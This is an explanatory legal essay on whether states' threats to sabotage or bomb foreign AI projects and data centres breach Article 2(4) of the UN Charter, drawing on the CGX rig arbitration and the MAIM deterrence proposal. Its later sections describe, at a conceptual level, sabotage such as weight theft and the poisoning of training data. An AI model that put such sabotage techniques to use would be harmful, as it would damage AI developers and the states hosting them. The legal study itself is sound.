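# Declared Threats of Force Against Foreign AI Projects Under Article 2(4) of the UN Charter

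## What Article 2(4) bans and why AI projects raise the question

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to attack one another or to threaten to do so. The Charter dates from 1945, and the UN now has 193 member states. Under the article, members "shall refrain in their international relations from the threat or use of force ...". The chief purpose of the UN is to keep international peace and security.

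Most legal argument since 1945 has concerned the use of force, and the ban on threats is less familiar. Suppose a government announces that it will bomb a rival's data centre if the rival trains an AI model beyond a certain size. If the announcement is a threat of the kind Article 2(4) bans, the government has already broken the law, even if the rival backs down and no attack follows.

### The rule and whom it binds

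Until 1945 states could threaten war about as freely as they could wage it. Kleczkowska's *Threats of Force and International Law* (2023) describes ultimatums, shows of strength and massing troops on a border as ordinary tools of policy at the time. Sturchler's *The Threat of Force in International Law* gives the example of Commodore Matthew Perry, who used American warships to force a treaty on Japan in 1854. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, tried to restrain "war", but governments got round this by not calling their military operations war. The US State Department officials who prepared the wording of Article 2(4) dropped the word "war". According to Sturchler, they meant "threat" and "force" to describe a single wrong, so that no government could escape the rule by its choice of words.

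Article 2(4) binds only states, and Pobjie (2024), in *Elements of Prohibited Force*, finds that both state practice and case law confirm this. An AI company or an armed group cannot breach it, although a state may be responsible for what they do on its instructions. A company can still be the target. Pobjie thinks the force probably has to be directed at another state, but a privately owned data centre stands on some state's territory.

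The drafting history and the case law both weigh against the argument that a precise strike on one building falls outside Article 2(4). The argument is that such a strike takes no land and topples no government, so it affects neither territorial integrity nor political independence. According to Pobjie, the drafters added the closing phrase about the UN's Purposes to close such loopholes. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, a state claimed only a right to enter another's territory to secure evidence, which is much less than a right to destroy chips there, and the judges still rejected the claim as "the manifestation of a policy of force".

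The ban also exists outside the Charter as customary law, which arises from what states generally do out of a sense of legal duty (*opinio juris*). The leading authority is the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and Against Nicaragua*. Nicaragua had sued the United States, which backed the contra rebels, over attacks on its territory and the mining of its ports. When the United States accepted the Court's jurisdiction, it had excluded disputes under multilateral treaties unless every treaty party that the decision would affect took part in the case. El Salvador, the main country the United States claimed to be defending, had not taken part, so the Court could not apply the Charter. It applied custom instead, and held by twelve votes to three that the United States had broken a customary duty not to use force.

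States break this rule often enough to raise doubt about whether it is customary law. The International Court of Justice answered that compliance need not be perfect, as long as states generally follow the rule and treat departures as breaches rather than as the start of a new rule. On this reasoning, a government that uses force and then pleads self-defence confirms the rule, because it is claiming an exception to it.

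It is less settled whether custom bans threats as firmly as it bans force. Kleczkowska argues that the ban on threats is binding treaty law but neither custom nor a peremptory norm (a rule that states cannot contract out of). She counted an act as a threat of force only where a state or an international organisation had called it one, and found that states seldom invoke the ban and international bodies seldom condemn breaches. She starts from the 2017–18 crisis between the United States and North Korea, in which President Trump promised "fire and fury". Neither government accused the other of violating Article 2(4), and the Security Council's resolutions of those months did not mention the ban on threats.

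The 1986 judgment supports the opposite view, because the judges treated the duty to abstain from "the threat or use of force" as one duty supported by one *opinio juris*. But that case was about mines and raids, not warnings, so it only weakly supports a separate customary rule against threats. The dispute usually makes no difference, since the Charter itself binds nearly every state that could threaten an AI project. It would matter if the threatening state were not a UN member, or if a court had no power to apply the Charter, as in 1986.

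### The two exceptions

The Charter permits force in self-defence and when the Security Council authorises it. Article 51 preserves each state's "inherent right" to individual or collective self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A state using this right must immediately report its actions to the Security Council, and the right lasts only until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. Customary law also requires the force to be necessary and proportionate. Collective self-defence means helping another state that is under attack. In the view of the International Court of Justice, the victim must declare that it has been attacked and ask for help.

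"Armed attack" is a narrower term than "force". In 1986 the Court reserved it for the gravest forms of force. It covers sending armed bands across a border on a significant scale, but not supplying rebels with weapons or logistics, though that may well breach the ban on threats and force. A state can therefore suffer unlawful force and still have no right to strike back under Article 51. A threat against an AI project is even harder to justify as self-defence, because a rival that is building a data centre or training a model has not, on the face of it, used force against anybody.

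The other exception is Security Council action under Chapter VII of the Charter. The Council first determines, under Article 39, that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then order measures short of force, such as cutting economic relations or communications (Article 41). If it considers that these would be inadequate or have proved inadequate, it may take military action (Article 42). A "threat to the peace" need not involve a threat of force, so the Council could decide that an AI project endangers peace even if the state behind it has threatened no one.

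Such a decision needs nine votes out of fifteen, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block it. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from certain votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes under Chapter VII. A permanent member can therefore veto action against its own AI project, so the Council is unlikely to authorise force against the United States or China, the two leading AI powers.

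### How much weight each legal source carries

Very few authorities deal with threats of force, and they do not all carry the same weight. The usual starting point for weighing them is Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the treaty that governs the Court. It directs the judges to apply treaties, custom and general principles of law, and to use judicial decisions and the writings of leading scholars only as "subsidiary means" for determining the rules.

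The UN Charter binds every member, and under Article 103 a member's Charter obligations prevail over its obligations under any other international agreement. The Charter does not define a threat. Lawyers interpret its words by the ordinary rules for treaties, which, as Pobjie sets them out, look to the ordinary meaning of the terms in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Those rules also take account of later practice if it shows that the parties agree on what the text means.

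The most important text on threats of force is the advisory opinion on nuclear weapons that the International Court of Justice (1996) gave at the request of the UN General Assembly. An advisory opinion is legal advice that the Court gives when a UN body asks it a legal question. It does not settle a dispute or bind any state. According to the Court, the body that asked usually decides whether and how to give effect to the answer.

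That is not a good reason to discount the opinion. Brown (2025), a judge of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, maintains that what judges declare in advisory opinions has no less weight and authority than what they declare in judgments, and that it limits how far states can judge their own conduct. The formal difference is also limited, because under Article 59 of the Statute a judgment binds only the parties, and only in that particular case. A state that had no part in the Nicaragua litigation is bound by neither the 1986 judgment nor the 1996 opinion, and for that state both are evidence of what the law is. The opinion's weakness is its lack of detail. The question was abstract and the judges declined to write "scenarios", so a legal adviser gets a general test and has to supply the facts.

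The 2007 arbitral award between Guyana and Suriname, which arose from a dispute over their maritime boundary, binds only those two states. It is useful to others because the arbitrators had to decide whether a real incident, a naval warning to the crew of an oil rig, was a threat of force. An adviser can use it as a precedent, though a later tribunal is free to disagree.

State practice is the hardest source to weigh. It can help to make custom and can show what UN members take the Charter to mean, but a run of unpunished threats does not by itself repeal Article 2(4). Sturchler points out that international law depends heavily on diplomatic protest, and that rules are said to erode when states put up with violations. He adds that neglect leads to more neglect, because the less anyone spells out what an unlawful threat is, the harder it becomes to condemn one convincingly. The North Korean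 episode can therefore be read as evidence that the ban has weakened, or only that two governments had no interest in arguing law. The 1986 test favours the second, more cautious reading, since nobody in that crisis claimed a legal right to make unlawful threats.

### Declaratory deterrence and AI projects

Declaratory deterrence is the attempt to stop a rival from doing something by announcing in advance how one will respond. The announcement usually includes a red line, the event that will trigger the response. Nuclear strategy made the practice routine. Sturchler traces its rise to the early Cold War, when American leaders concluded from the failed appeasement of Hitler at Munich that aggression had to be resisted from the start, and when a paralysed Security Council could protect nobody. The threat of swift military action became a fixed part of US strategy. After 1989 Washington argued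 that credible threats were a necessary part of diplomacy with persistent rule-breakers. Such threats are attractive because, when they work, they achieve their aim without loss of life.

Deterrence works only if the rival believes the warning, as the International Court of Justice noted in 1996. A specific and credible red line therefore deters better than a vague one, but it also makes it harder for the government to deny that it has made a threat.

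AI projects, meaning efforts by states or companies to build advanced AI, have become possible targets of such threats because they could shift the balance of power and because they depend on large physical sites. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a "Threat of Sabotage" scenario in which states hold back one another's AI progress by threatening to interfere with it, for fear that a rival will gain a decisive military advantage. They argue that the scenario is stable only if each side can see and reach the other's projects. Both conditions probably hold at present, because training the most advanced models takes many thousands of specialised chips, which need large buildings, heavy power supplies and cooling plant at a fixed address. A rival can find such a site on satellite images and name it in a speech.

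Barnett and Scher are not confident that this will last. Security at an AI project would have to be good enough to keep terrorists from stealing the technology, yet poor enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the project. They also rate the risk of war in this scenario as high.

Strategists have nonetheless proposed such threats as policy. The most prominent proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is a 2025 plan for rivals to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. In 2026, Iran threatened AI data centres in the Gulf.

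### The order of the questions

A legal adviser assessing such a declaration can first check whether it is a threat, and then whether it threatens force. If either answer is no, the declaration falls outside Article 2(4) and the adviser need not consider self-defence.

1. Is the statement a threat, and did a state make it? A think-tank paper that recommends a red line is not a threat by any government.
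2. Is the threatened act force? Bombing a data centre is, and on the usual reading economic sanctions are not. Sabotage by computer code needs more thought.
3. Would that force be lawful, either as self-defence or because a treaty or the Security Council permits it? Under the 1996 opinion, a threat to use force that would itself be unlawful is unlawful too.
4. If the force would be unlawful, what follows for the state that made the threat, and what may the threatened state do about it?

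## Deciding whether a statement is a threat by a state

Most hostile remarks that governments make about one another are not threats of force. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for developing and codifying international law, tried to define a threat of aggression for a code of international crimes but set the subject aside in 1995 as too vague. Legal advisers therefore start from scholars' definitions and test them against the few decided cases.

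### Four definitions

Roscini (2007), in *Threats of armed force and contemporary international law*, collects the main attempts to define a threat and adds his own. Lawyers most often quote the definition that Ian Brownlie, a British international lawyer, gave in 1963. In 1988, Romana Sadurska treated a threat as an act of communication. Sturchler, as quoted by Kleczkowska, gives most weight to credibility.

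| Author | What a threat is | Does it need a demand? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brownlie | "an express or implied promise by a government of a resort to force" | Yes | A government must make it |
| Sadurska | A message that force will follow if the audience breaks a rule or refuses a demand | Yes | A decision-maker must direct it at an audience |
| Sturchler | A signal that force is a real prospect | No stated demand | It must seem rational to carry out, and the state must be ready to risk a clash |
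| Roscini | An explicit or implicit promise of future armed force against one or more states | No | The force must be unlawful, and the threatening state must control whether it happens |

Roscini argues that a threat need not include a demand, because otherwise a delirious dictator who vowed to annihilate another state would escape the ban if he made no demand. Kleczkowska agrees, because Article 2(4) does not mention demands, though she notes that unconditional threats are very rare, since states threaten in order to get something. In a standard commentary on the Charter, however, Albrecht Randelzhofer and Oliver Dörr hold that a threat is unlawful only if it is meant to produce a specific reaction from the target.

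The dispute over whether a threat must include a demand seldom affects AI red lines, which include one by design, such as not to train a model or finish a site. It would matter if a government announced that it was going to destroy a rival's data centre whatever the rival did. Roscini's view that no demand is needed is better here, because the narrower view would make that announcement lawful but prohibit the less extreme threat to destroy the data centre unless a demand was met.

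Roscini's definition makes unlawfulness part of what a threat is, which is a drawback for an adviser. Under it, a government that promises to resist an invasion has made no threat. It is simpler to count as a threat of force any signal, in words or conduct, that a state will or may use armed force against another state, and then ask whether that force would be lawful.

The definitions also leave open whose impression counts. Sadurska described a threat as designed to create "apprehension, anxiety and eventual fear" in the target, and Kleczkowska accepts that the target's judgment will always play a part. If only that judgment mattered, a nervous government could make any speech count as a threat. The International Law Commission, in its abandoned draft, asked whether the target had "good reason" to believe that aggression was being seriously considered. That standard is sensible because an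 outsider can check it against the facts.

### Whether the state is speaking

The usual rules for attributing conduct to a state come from the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility. The conduct of any state organ counts as the state's, whatever the organ's rank, even if officials acting in their official capacity exceed their orders. Private conduct counts only in special cases, for instance if the state directs or controls it, or later acknowledges and adopts it as its own.

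Statements by presidents and by foreign or defence ministers are the easiest to attribute to a state. In the 1974 Nuclear Tests cases, the International Court of Justice treated public statements by the French president and ministers as commitments by France. Brownlie, as counsel for Libya, later relied on that ruling to argue that a government's intention to threaten can be inferred from what its ministers and head of state tell the media. A president's post on social media is no different in principle from a speech. Statements by a single member of parliament are harder to attribute to the state, because parliament is a state organ but one member does not ordinarily speak for it.

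According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, explicit threats can appear in legislation, policy documents and messages between governments as well as in speeches. Roscini accepts that laws and policy documents can be threats if they are precise enough about their targets and content. One of his examples is the Chinese law of 2005 that commits the state to "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes. Kleczkowska mentions a closer parallel to an AI red line. In the 1990s the Turkish parliament gave the government powers, including military ones, to defend Turkish interests if Greece extended its territorial waters in the Aegean. Greece called this a breach of Article 2(4).

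A promise in a national AI strategy to "protect our technological lead" would fail Roscini's test because it identifies neither a target nor a response. A published doctrine that the armed forces will disable any foreign training run above a stated size might pass, even if it names no country, because the few states that could attempt such a run are well known.

### Whether the message reaches the target and is believable

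A threat can only work on a government that knows about it. Roscini therefore excludes secret military exercises, which may be preparations for aggression but are not threats. If an intelligence service secretly plans to corrupt a rival's training run, the plan may lead to an unlawful act, but it is not a threat until the service lets the rival find out. The speaker must also be able to bring about or prevent the harm. If a state tells its neighbour that a third country is about to bomb the neighbour's data centre, and has no control over that country, it is giving a warning rather than making a threat.

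The clearest form of threat is an ultimatum, which contains a demand and often a deadline. Governments more often use vaguer phrases, partly because they can deny that these are threats. Roscini lists several, such as "we have not ruled out anything" and "we must keep our options open", and thinks they can amount to a threat, especially if officials repeat them consistently. Libya made this argument in the 1990s in its case against the United Kingdom and the United States over the bombing of an airliner above Lockerbie, Scotland. It argued that Libyans had reason to take such phrases seriously because American aircraft had bombed Libyan cities in 1986. The United Kingdom answered that ambiguous public remarks did not prove an imminent threat, and the United States said it had not decided on any option. The judges never settled the question.

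In judging credibility, Kleczkowska considers the state's past conduct, its relations with the target, its military capacity, any visible preparations, and whether the domestic body that authorizes force (Congress in the United States) has approved it. She follows other scholars in treating blunt talk from a weak, remote and traditionally peaceful state as verbal excess. But targets can misjudge credibility, as India did in 1962 when it dismissed Chinese threats over the two countries' Himalayan border as a bluff before China attacked on 20 October.

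Whether the threatened harm must be near is disputed, and this matters for red lines that a rival may not reach for years. Roscini does not require it to be near. Jankovic and Roeben (2024), in *The threat of Russia's force in Ukraine*, say that imminence makes a threat more credible but would not exclude more distant threats from Article 2(4). A declaration that a state will bomb a training site "if it is ever completed" can therefore be a threat today. It already puts pressure on the rival's decision whether to build.

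### The order to the CGX rig

In 2000, Guyana and Suriname, neighbours on the north coast of South America, disagreed about their maritime boundary. Guyana had licensed CGX, a Canadian oil company, to explore in the disputed waters, and the drilling rig *C.E. Thornton* was working there for CGX. Shortly after midnight, on 3 June by most accounts, two Surinamese navy gunboats approached the rig. The United Nations' *Award in the arbitration regarding the delimitation of the maritime boundary* (2007) contains the witness evidence.

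Graham Barber, who was in overall charge of the rig's operations, testified that the boats shone searchlights on the rig. A naval officer told the crew by radio several times that they were in Surinamese waters and had 12 hours to leave or "face the consequences". Barber and the others in authority on board met and decided they had no alternative but to go. Edward Netterville, the rig supervisor, remembered the phrase as "the consequences will be yours". He took it to mean that after 12 hours the gunboat crews would feel free to use armed force, and said that in over forty years in the industry he had never heard of a rig being driven off this way.

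Major J.P. Jones, who gave the order, largely agreed about the words. Jones had told the rig's crew to stop work and leave within 12 hours, or the consequences would be theirs. When they asked for more time, Jones allowed them 24 hours. The boats left after about an hour. But Jones testified that he would "definitely not have used force" if the rig had stayed. He had no instructions to use force, no suitable weapons and no orders to board. The captains of both gunboats confirmed that they had no instructions about force. One of them, R.S. Bhola, had carried out at least 30 patrols, mostly to expel unlicensed fishermen, without ever using force, and saw removing the rig as much the same kind of job.

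The arbitrators acknowledged that the witnesses disagreed about what the "consequences" would have been, but still held that Jones's order was "an explicit threat that force might be used" if the crew disobeyed. They then quoted the 1996 test and found a breach of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the Charter and general international law.

"Explicit" is a surprising word for an order that never mentioned force, and Kleczkowska more naturally lists Guyana's claim as an example of an indirect threat. The label makes no legal difference, since Article 2(4) covers both explicit and indirect threats. The word "might" is more important, because it means Guyana did not have to show that Suriname had decided to attack, or even that an attack was likely.

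### Suriname's defences and Guyana's remedy

Suriname argued that its navy had only been enforcing the law. Its mining decree made unlicensed mining punishable by up to two years in prison, and the government had consulted the Attorney General before the operation. Suriname also cited the Fisheries Jurisdiction case between Spain and Canada, in which the International Court of Justice regarded boarding, arrest and minimum force as ordinary parts of fisheries enforcement. Guyana replied that the Court had only been interpreting the terms on which Canada had accepted its jurisdiction.

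The arbitrators agreed that a state may use force to enforce its law if the force is unavoidable, reasonable and necessary, but they thought Suriname's action "seemed more akin to a threat of military action". They relied mainly on Netterville and Barber, who heard the order, and gave less weight to the officer who issued it. A state that threatens an AI project abroad would have an even weaker enforcement argument. Suriname claimed the waters in question, whereas no government has police powers over a data centre on another state's undisputed territory.

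Suriname argued in the alternative that Guyana had acted wrongly by authorising the drilling, and that its own response was a lawful countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act meant to make another state stop its own breach. The arbitrators held that countermeasures may not involve force, so the threat alone ruled out this defence. Suriname could instead have used the Convention's compulsory procedures, and in an emergency could have asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea for interim measures. By the same reasoning, even if a rival's AI project broke a treaty, the breach would not entitle another state to threaten to bomb the project.

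Guyana won on the law but received no separate remedy for the threat. It had asked for at least $33,851,776 and an order against further threats. The arbitrators refused the order because they thought their boundary ruling, which gave Guyana undisputed title to the place where the incident happened, had "sufficiently addressed" the injury. For the same reason, they declined to determine the extent of Suriname's responsibility. They rejected the claim for money because Guyana had not proved its losses.

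### Whether the arbitrators had the power to decide

The most vulnerable part of the award is the ruling that the arbitrators could decide on breaches of the Charter. Their authority came from the Law of the Sea Convention, and Suriname objected that this gave them no jurisdiction over violations of the Charter or of customary law. The arbitrators relied on Article 293 of the Convention, under which a court "having jurisdiction under this section" applies the Convention and other compatible rules of international law. They also cited the Saiga case, in which the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea had used general rules on force to judge how Guinea arrested a ship.

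Article 293 settles which law a court applies once it has jurisdiction over a dispute, but it does not obviously let the court rule on breaches of other treaties. Saiga is also a limited precedent, because using general rules to judge an arrest at sea is a smaller step than declaring a breach of the Charter. The arbitrators added that Suriname had broken the Convention's own rules on disputed waters, but those rules require states to negotiate and not to obstruct a final agreement, and do not deal with force.

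This criticism concerns whether the arbitrators had the power to decide the question, so it does not affect their reasoning on what a threat is. Article 301 of the Convention also bans threats of force, which gave them a basis within the Convention for the same finding. An adviser can still cite their reasoning, but should expect an opponent to say that it came from a body acting outside its powers.

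Suriname also objected that, between the incident and the start of the case in February 2004, Guyana had never said it considered the Convention violated. The arbitrators did not accept that this barred the claim, because they saw the incident as part of a boundary dispute that the two governments had been discussing for decades. A government whose AI project is threatened may have no such long-running dispute to rely on, so it would be wise to protest promptly.

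### What the award means for AI projects

The award shows that an official can threaten force without mentioning it, but that conclusion depended heavily on the setting. The crew heard the word "consequences" at night, from armed boats, with a deadline. If a trade minister warned of "consequences" for a foreign AI project, and the minister's government normally responded to such disputes with export controls on chips, the remark would probably not be a threat of force. The adviser has to look at what means the speaker has and which of them the state has used before.

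A bluff can also be a threat. The arbitrators found that Suriname had made a threat despite Jones's lack of orders and weapons. They did not explain why these facts made no difference, but the likely reason is that nobody on the rig could have known them. The UN Secretary-General similarly remarked in 1952 that a person who threatens to kill may not intend to do it, and that the threat is then a form of intimidation and "blackmail". Roscini also holds that what matters is an intention to threaten, not an intention to attack.

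Credibility is therefore best judged by what the target could reasonably know. If everyone can see that a state's aircraft and missiles cannot reach a site, its promise to bomb the site may be only rhetoric. Cyber sabotage is different because outsiders can seldom tell whether a state has already planted malicious code in a rival's systems. A government that falsely hints it has done so would find it hard to argue later that nobody should have believed it.

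The arbitrators found a breach of the ban on threats between states even though Jones spoke by radio to the crew of a commercial rig and sent nothing to the government of Guyana. They also rejected the idea that a claim like Guyana's must concern a threat "against the territorial integrity or political independence" of a state. A navy or a missile command that tells a cloud-computing company to evacuate its data centre can therefore breach Article 2(4) even if it never contacts the host government.

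Guyana brought the claim as the state that had licensed the work and claimed the waters. By analogy, the natural complainant for a threatened data centre is the state where it stands. The award gives less support to a claim by the company's home state, if that is a different country. A data centre on undisputed land is also a simpler case than the rig, which was in disputed waters.

### Threats without words

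A state can make a threat with troops, ships or exercises even if no official says anything. Roscini points out that the same manoeuvre can be preparation for an attack, a threat or a lawful act, depending on the state's intention. That makes implied threats hard to prove, as Nicaragua learned from the 1986 judgment in its case against the United States.

Nicaragua complained that the United States was holding continuous military and naval manoeuvres near its borders. It said that the United States had officially acknowledged them as a programme of "perception management", and that they were part of a wider policy of force meant to intimidate Nicaragua's government into accepting American political demands. The judges were not satisfied that the manoeuvres, "in the circumstances in which they were held", breached the ban on threats. They gave little explanation, and an adviser should not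 read the ruling as a general licence for exercises. In the same judgment they held that no general rule limits a state's level of armaments unless the state has accepted one. By the same logic, a government does not threaten force merely by building powerful AI, even for its armed forces.

The European Union's fact-finding mission on the 2008 war in Georgia later offered a more usable test. Its report described a demonstration of force as a threat if the activity is "non-routine, suspiciously timed, scaled up, intensified, geographically proximate". The activity should also imitate a real military clash and carry an evident foreign-policy message. China's missile tests near Taiwan in March 1996 fit this description well. They took place days before Taiwan's first direct presidential election and close to its two largest ports. Roscini reports that the stock market and the currency fell abruptly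 and that people hoarded food. A threat against an AI project could do similar damage without any attack, by frightening off investors, insurers and staff.

Russia's build-up around Ukraine in late 2021 was a harder case, because Russia kept denying that it meant anything by it. Jankovic and Roeben describe between 100,000 and 190,000 soldiers, some in Crimea and Belarus, with medical units, logistics, missile systems and warships. The Russian representative told the Security Council that troop movements on Russian soil were a domestic matter, and China supported this position. Ukraine's reaction was mixed. Its head of defence intelligence predicted an attack by late January, but President Zelensky urged people not to panic and asked anyone with firm information about an invasion to share it.

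Jankovic and Roeben argue that other states can confirm a threat when the target ignores it or plays it down, perhaps to protect its economy. On a purely subjective test, Zelensky's calm might otherwise suggest that there was no threat. Jankovic and Roeben also warn that other states' statements are political and may conflict. The United States and the United Kingdom warned of an invasion, while Turkey's president called it unrealistic. The deployment of field medical units and assault landing ships was more reliable evidence than any of these statements, since an army does not normally bring them to a routine drill.

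Peters (2022), in *Russia's Threat to Ukraine a Violation of International Law*, concluded on 4 February, almost three weeks before the invasion, that Russia's troops and its joint manoeuvres with Belarus were already unlawful threats. She saw them as an attempt to stop Ukraine from joining NATO, a choice that belonged to Ukraine.

A state might threaten an AI project through conduct alone, for example by rehearsing air strikes on a mock-up of a rival's data centre or repeatedly flying armed drones around its power station. Satellite photographs of the site would not be enough by themselves, because states watch one another constantly. Publishing the photographs with target markings during a dispute over the project would be much stronger evidence of a threat. An official denial would carry some weight, but it would not outweigh conduct that has no other sensible explanation.

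### Common mistakes

A policy proposal about AI is not a threat by a state unless the state adopts it. Private authors wrote the MAIM plan for deterrence by sabotage, so it was not a threat by the United States or any other state, however precisely it describes attacks on data centres. The same is true of a retired general's newspaper article or a think tank's war game, even if the government helped to pay for the research. If a minister announces that the plan is now government policy, the state has made the threat itself, and a rival state that wants to complain should cite the minister's announcement.

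Article 2(4) applies to states "in their international relations", so a government's threats against companies at home should not be counted. If a government warns a domestic AI company that soldiers will seize its computers, national law and perhaps human rights law govern the threat. Article 2(4) might apply if the computers belonged to a foreign government.

Advisers can also read too much into the word "threat". Officials often call a rival's AI programme a threat to national security, usually meaning that it is dangerous, and calling it dangerous is not a promise to attack it. But such language becomes relevant if the same officials then say that they will "remove" the danger, or if the armed forces begin to move.

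## Deciding whether the threatened act is force

After establishing that a state has made a threat, a legal adviser identifies the threatened act, because Article 2(4) bans only threats of force. A government might try to stop a rival's AI project by cutting off its supply of chips, stealing the finished model, corrupting the training data or bombing the building, and not all of these are force. Hollis and van Benthem (2021), in *What Would Happen If States Started Looking at Cyber Operations*, regard it as clear that threats of economic or political intervention fall outside the ban. Sabotage that ruins a project without an explosion is harder to classify.

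### Armed force and economic pressure

"Force" in Article 2(4) means armed force. Randelzhofer and Dörr call this the correct and prevailing view in their Charter commentary, which is quoted in *Use of force* by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre. The Charter's preamble and several later articles use the phrase "armed force", and at the San Francisco conference in 1945 delegates rejected a Brazilian proposal to extend the ban to economic measures.

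A ban on selling advanced chips to a rival is not force, however badly it slows the rival's AI project, and neither are financial sanctions. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, classifies sanctions as retorsion, the legal term for unfriendly but lawful acts. The 1986 Nicaragua judgment supports this. The United States had stopped aid to Nicaragua, cut imports of its sugar and imposed a trade embargo, and the judges did not regard these measures as unlawful intervention, let alone force. They did find that the embargo breached a 1956 friendship treaty between the two countries, so an adviser should still check trade agreements.

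An export ban can amount to force, depending on how a state enforces it. If a state threatened to use its navy to close a rival's ports to ships carrying chips, it would be threatening a blockade, which the UN General Assembly included in its 1974 list of acts of aggression.

### The scale-and-effects test

In its 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice said that Article 2(4) applies to any use of force, whatever the weapon. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, concludes that computer code can be a weapon too, and that what matters is the harm it does. The usual measure of that harm comes from the Court's 1986 judgment, which distinguished an armed attack from "a mere frontier incident" by the operation's "scale and effects".

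The Tallinn Manual 2.0, published in 2017, applies the phrase "scale and effects" to cyber operations. Under its Rule 69, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as force. Legal experts began the project in 2009, after government lawyers across NATO had struggled to classify the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia. The manual is an academic work and binds no state.

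The International Court of Justice had used "scale and effects" only to identify armed attacks. The Dutch government, in a position paper on the Cyber Policy Portal, saw no reason not to use the same approach to identify uses of force. The two thresholds can still differ, because an adviser compares the cyber operation with an ordinary use of force to decide whether it is force, and with a grave one to decide whether it is an armed attack.

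Michael Schmitt, an American law professor who directed the Tallinn project, recounts its reasoning in the Lieber Institute's *The Evolution of Cyber Jus ad Bellum Thresholds*. The 1986 judges had held that the United States used force merely by arming and training the contras. Schmitt inferred that an act can be force even if it does not itself break anything or injure anyone. To decide which non-destructive acts qualify, he proposed several factors in 1999, and the Tallinn experts adopted and extended them. The main ones are:

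- how severe the harm is, and how soon and how directly it follows
- how far the operation intrudes into the target's systems
- whether anyone can measure the damage
- how far the military or the state is involved
- what kind of target it is, for instance critical infrastructure

The Dutch government calls these factors indications rather than binding criteria, and careful lawyers can weigh them differently. But they have become the usual terms for discussing the threshold. When Schmitt surveyed official positions in 2022, most states had not addressed the threshold, but nearly all of those that had, including Australia, Canada, Germany and Norway, used some version of the Tallinn approach. The United States had already accepted that cyber operations could be force, a position the Congressional Research Service (2024) traces to a September 2012 statement by Harold Koh, then the State Department's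 legal adviser. Koh's examples were all catastrophic: a nuclear meltdown, a dam opened above a populated area, and aircraft crashing after an attack on air traffic control.

Rule 70 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0, on threats of force, applies the 1996 test to cyber operations. A state can make such a threat in a speech about a future cyberattack or by using a cyber operation to communicate the threat.

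### The MAIM proposal

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) sets out the MAIM plan. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state racing alone to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, endangers its rivals because it could lose control of the AI, putting everyone at risk, or keep control and dominate everyone else. They therefore expect rivals to try to disable the project before it is finished.

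Their other premise is that rivals can do this fairly easily. Above-ground data centres cannot currently be defended against hypersonic missiles. Building them deep underground would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and they would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. A state that wants an AI monopoly must therefore expect sabotage, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the AI superpowers are already in this position.

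They arrange the possible attacks as an escalation ladder, a sequence of increasingly serious steps that gives the other side chances to back down. The right-hand column below gives the result of the scale-and-effects test for each step.

| Rung | What it includes | Is it force? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on AI developers' messages, devices and buildings | No |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, degrading training runs, making chips fail more often | Usually not, unless it destroys equipment |
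| Overt cyberattack | Attacking data centres, their cooling or nearby power plants; deleting code | Yes if it destroys equipment, disputed if it only stops things working |
| Kinetic attack | Striking data centres or their power plants | Yes |
| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centres or targets unrelated to AI | Yes, if the attacks are military |

In an appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues deny advocating attacks on other countries' AI facilities. They say they are describing a deterrence dynamic, much as Cold War analysts described mutual assured destruction without wanting a nuclear war. That is fair as far as attacks are concerned, but they do give advice about threats. They recommend that each side make it common knowledge that it is ready to carry out sabotage, and that states improve their ability to attack AI projects by cyber means. A government that followed the first recommendation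 could breach Article 2(4) merely by announcing its readiness.

### Espionage and stolen models

Spying on an AI project is not force, because it leaves the project working as before. Rule 32 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0 treats peacetime cyber espionage as lawful in itself, though the method may be unlawful. According to The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, the manual's experts could not agree whether remote spying breaks the law if it is severe enough.

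Hendrycks and colleagues classify the theft of model weights, the numbers that store what a trained model has learned, as covert sabotage, but legally it is much closer to espionage. The owner loses exclusive control of a very valuable asset but can still run the model. A government that threatens to steal a rival's weights has therefore not threatened force.

A spy and a saboteur often need the same access to a computer system. Hollis and van Benthem give the example of the 2020 SolarWinds operation, in which hackers planted a hidden way into software that thousands of organisations used. The public evidence pointed only to theft of data, but the hackers could have used the same access to disable services and restart machines. Hollis and van Benthem therefore suggest that such access may itself be an implied threat of force. Buchan agrees that planting software capable of an attack may be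 an unlawful threat, though not a use of force.

Code planted in a foreign system is not a threat while it stays secret, because a threat must be communicated to its target. But if officials hint during a dispute that a data centre's cooling may fail, code already planted in the cooling controls makes the hint credible, and the adviser can treat the hint and the code together as a threat.

### Corrupted data and training runs

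Covert sabotage of the training process is the step on the ladder that differs most from traditional warfare. One technique is data poisoning, in which an attacker alters the data a model learns from so that the model performs badly or behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Kurosaki mentions research finding that an attacker could have poisoned parts of the datasets behind major AI models for as little as $60.

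In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen examine whether the United States could lawfully poison the data used by China's AI programme. They think data poisoning is unlikely to be a use of force, and they say the same of the vast majority of cyber operations, even those that cause some disruption or deny someone the use of a system. They also say that they are not advocating such operations.

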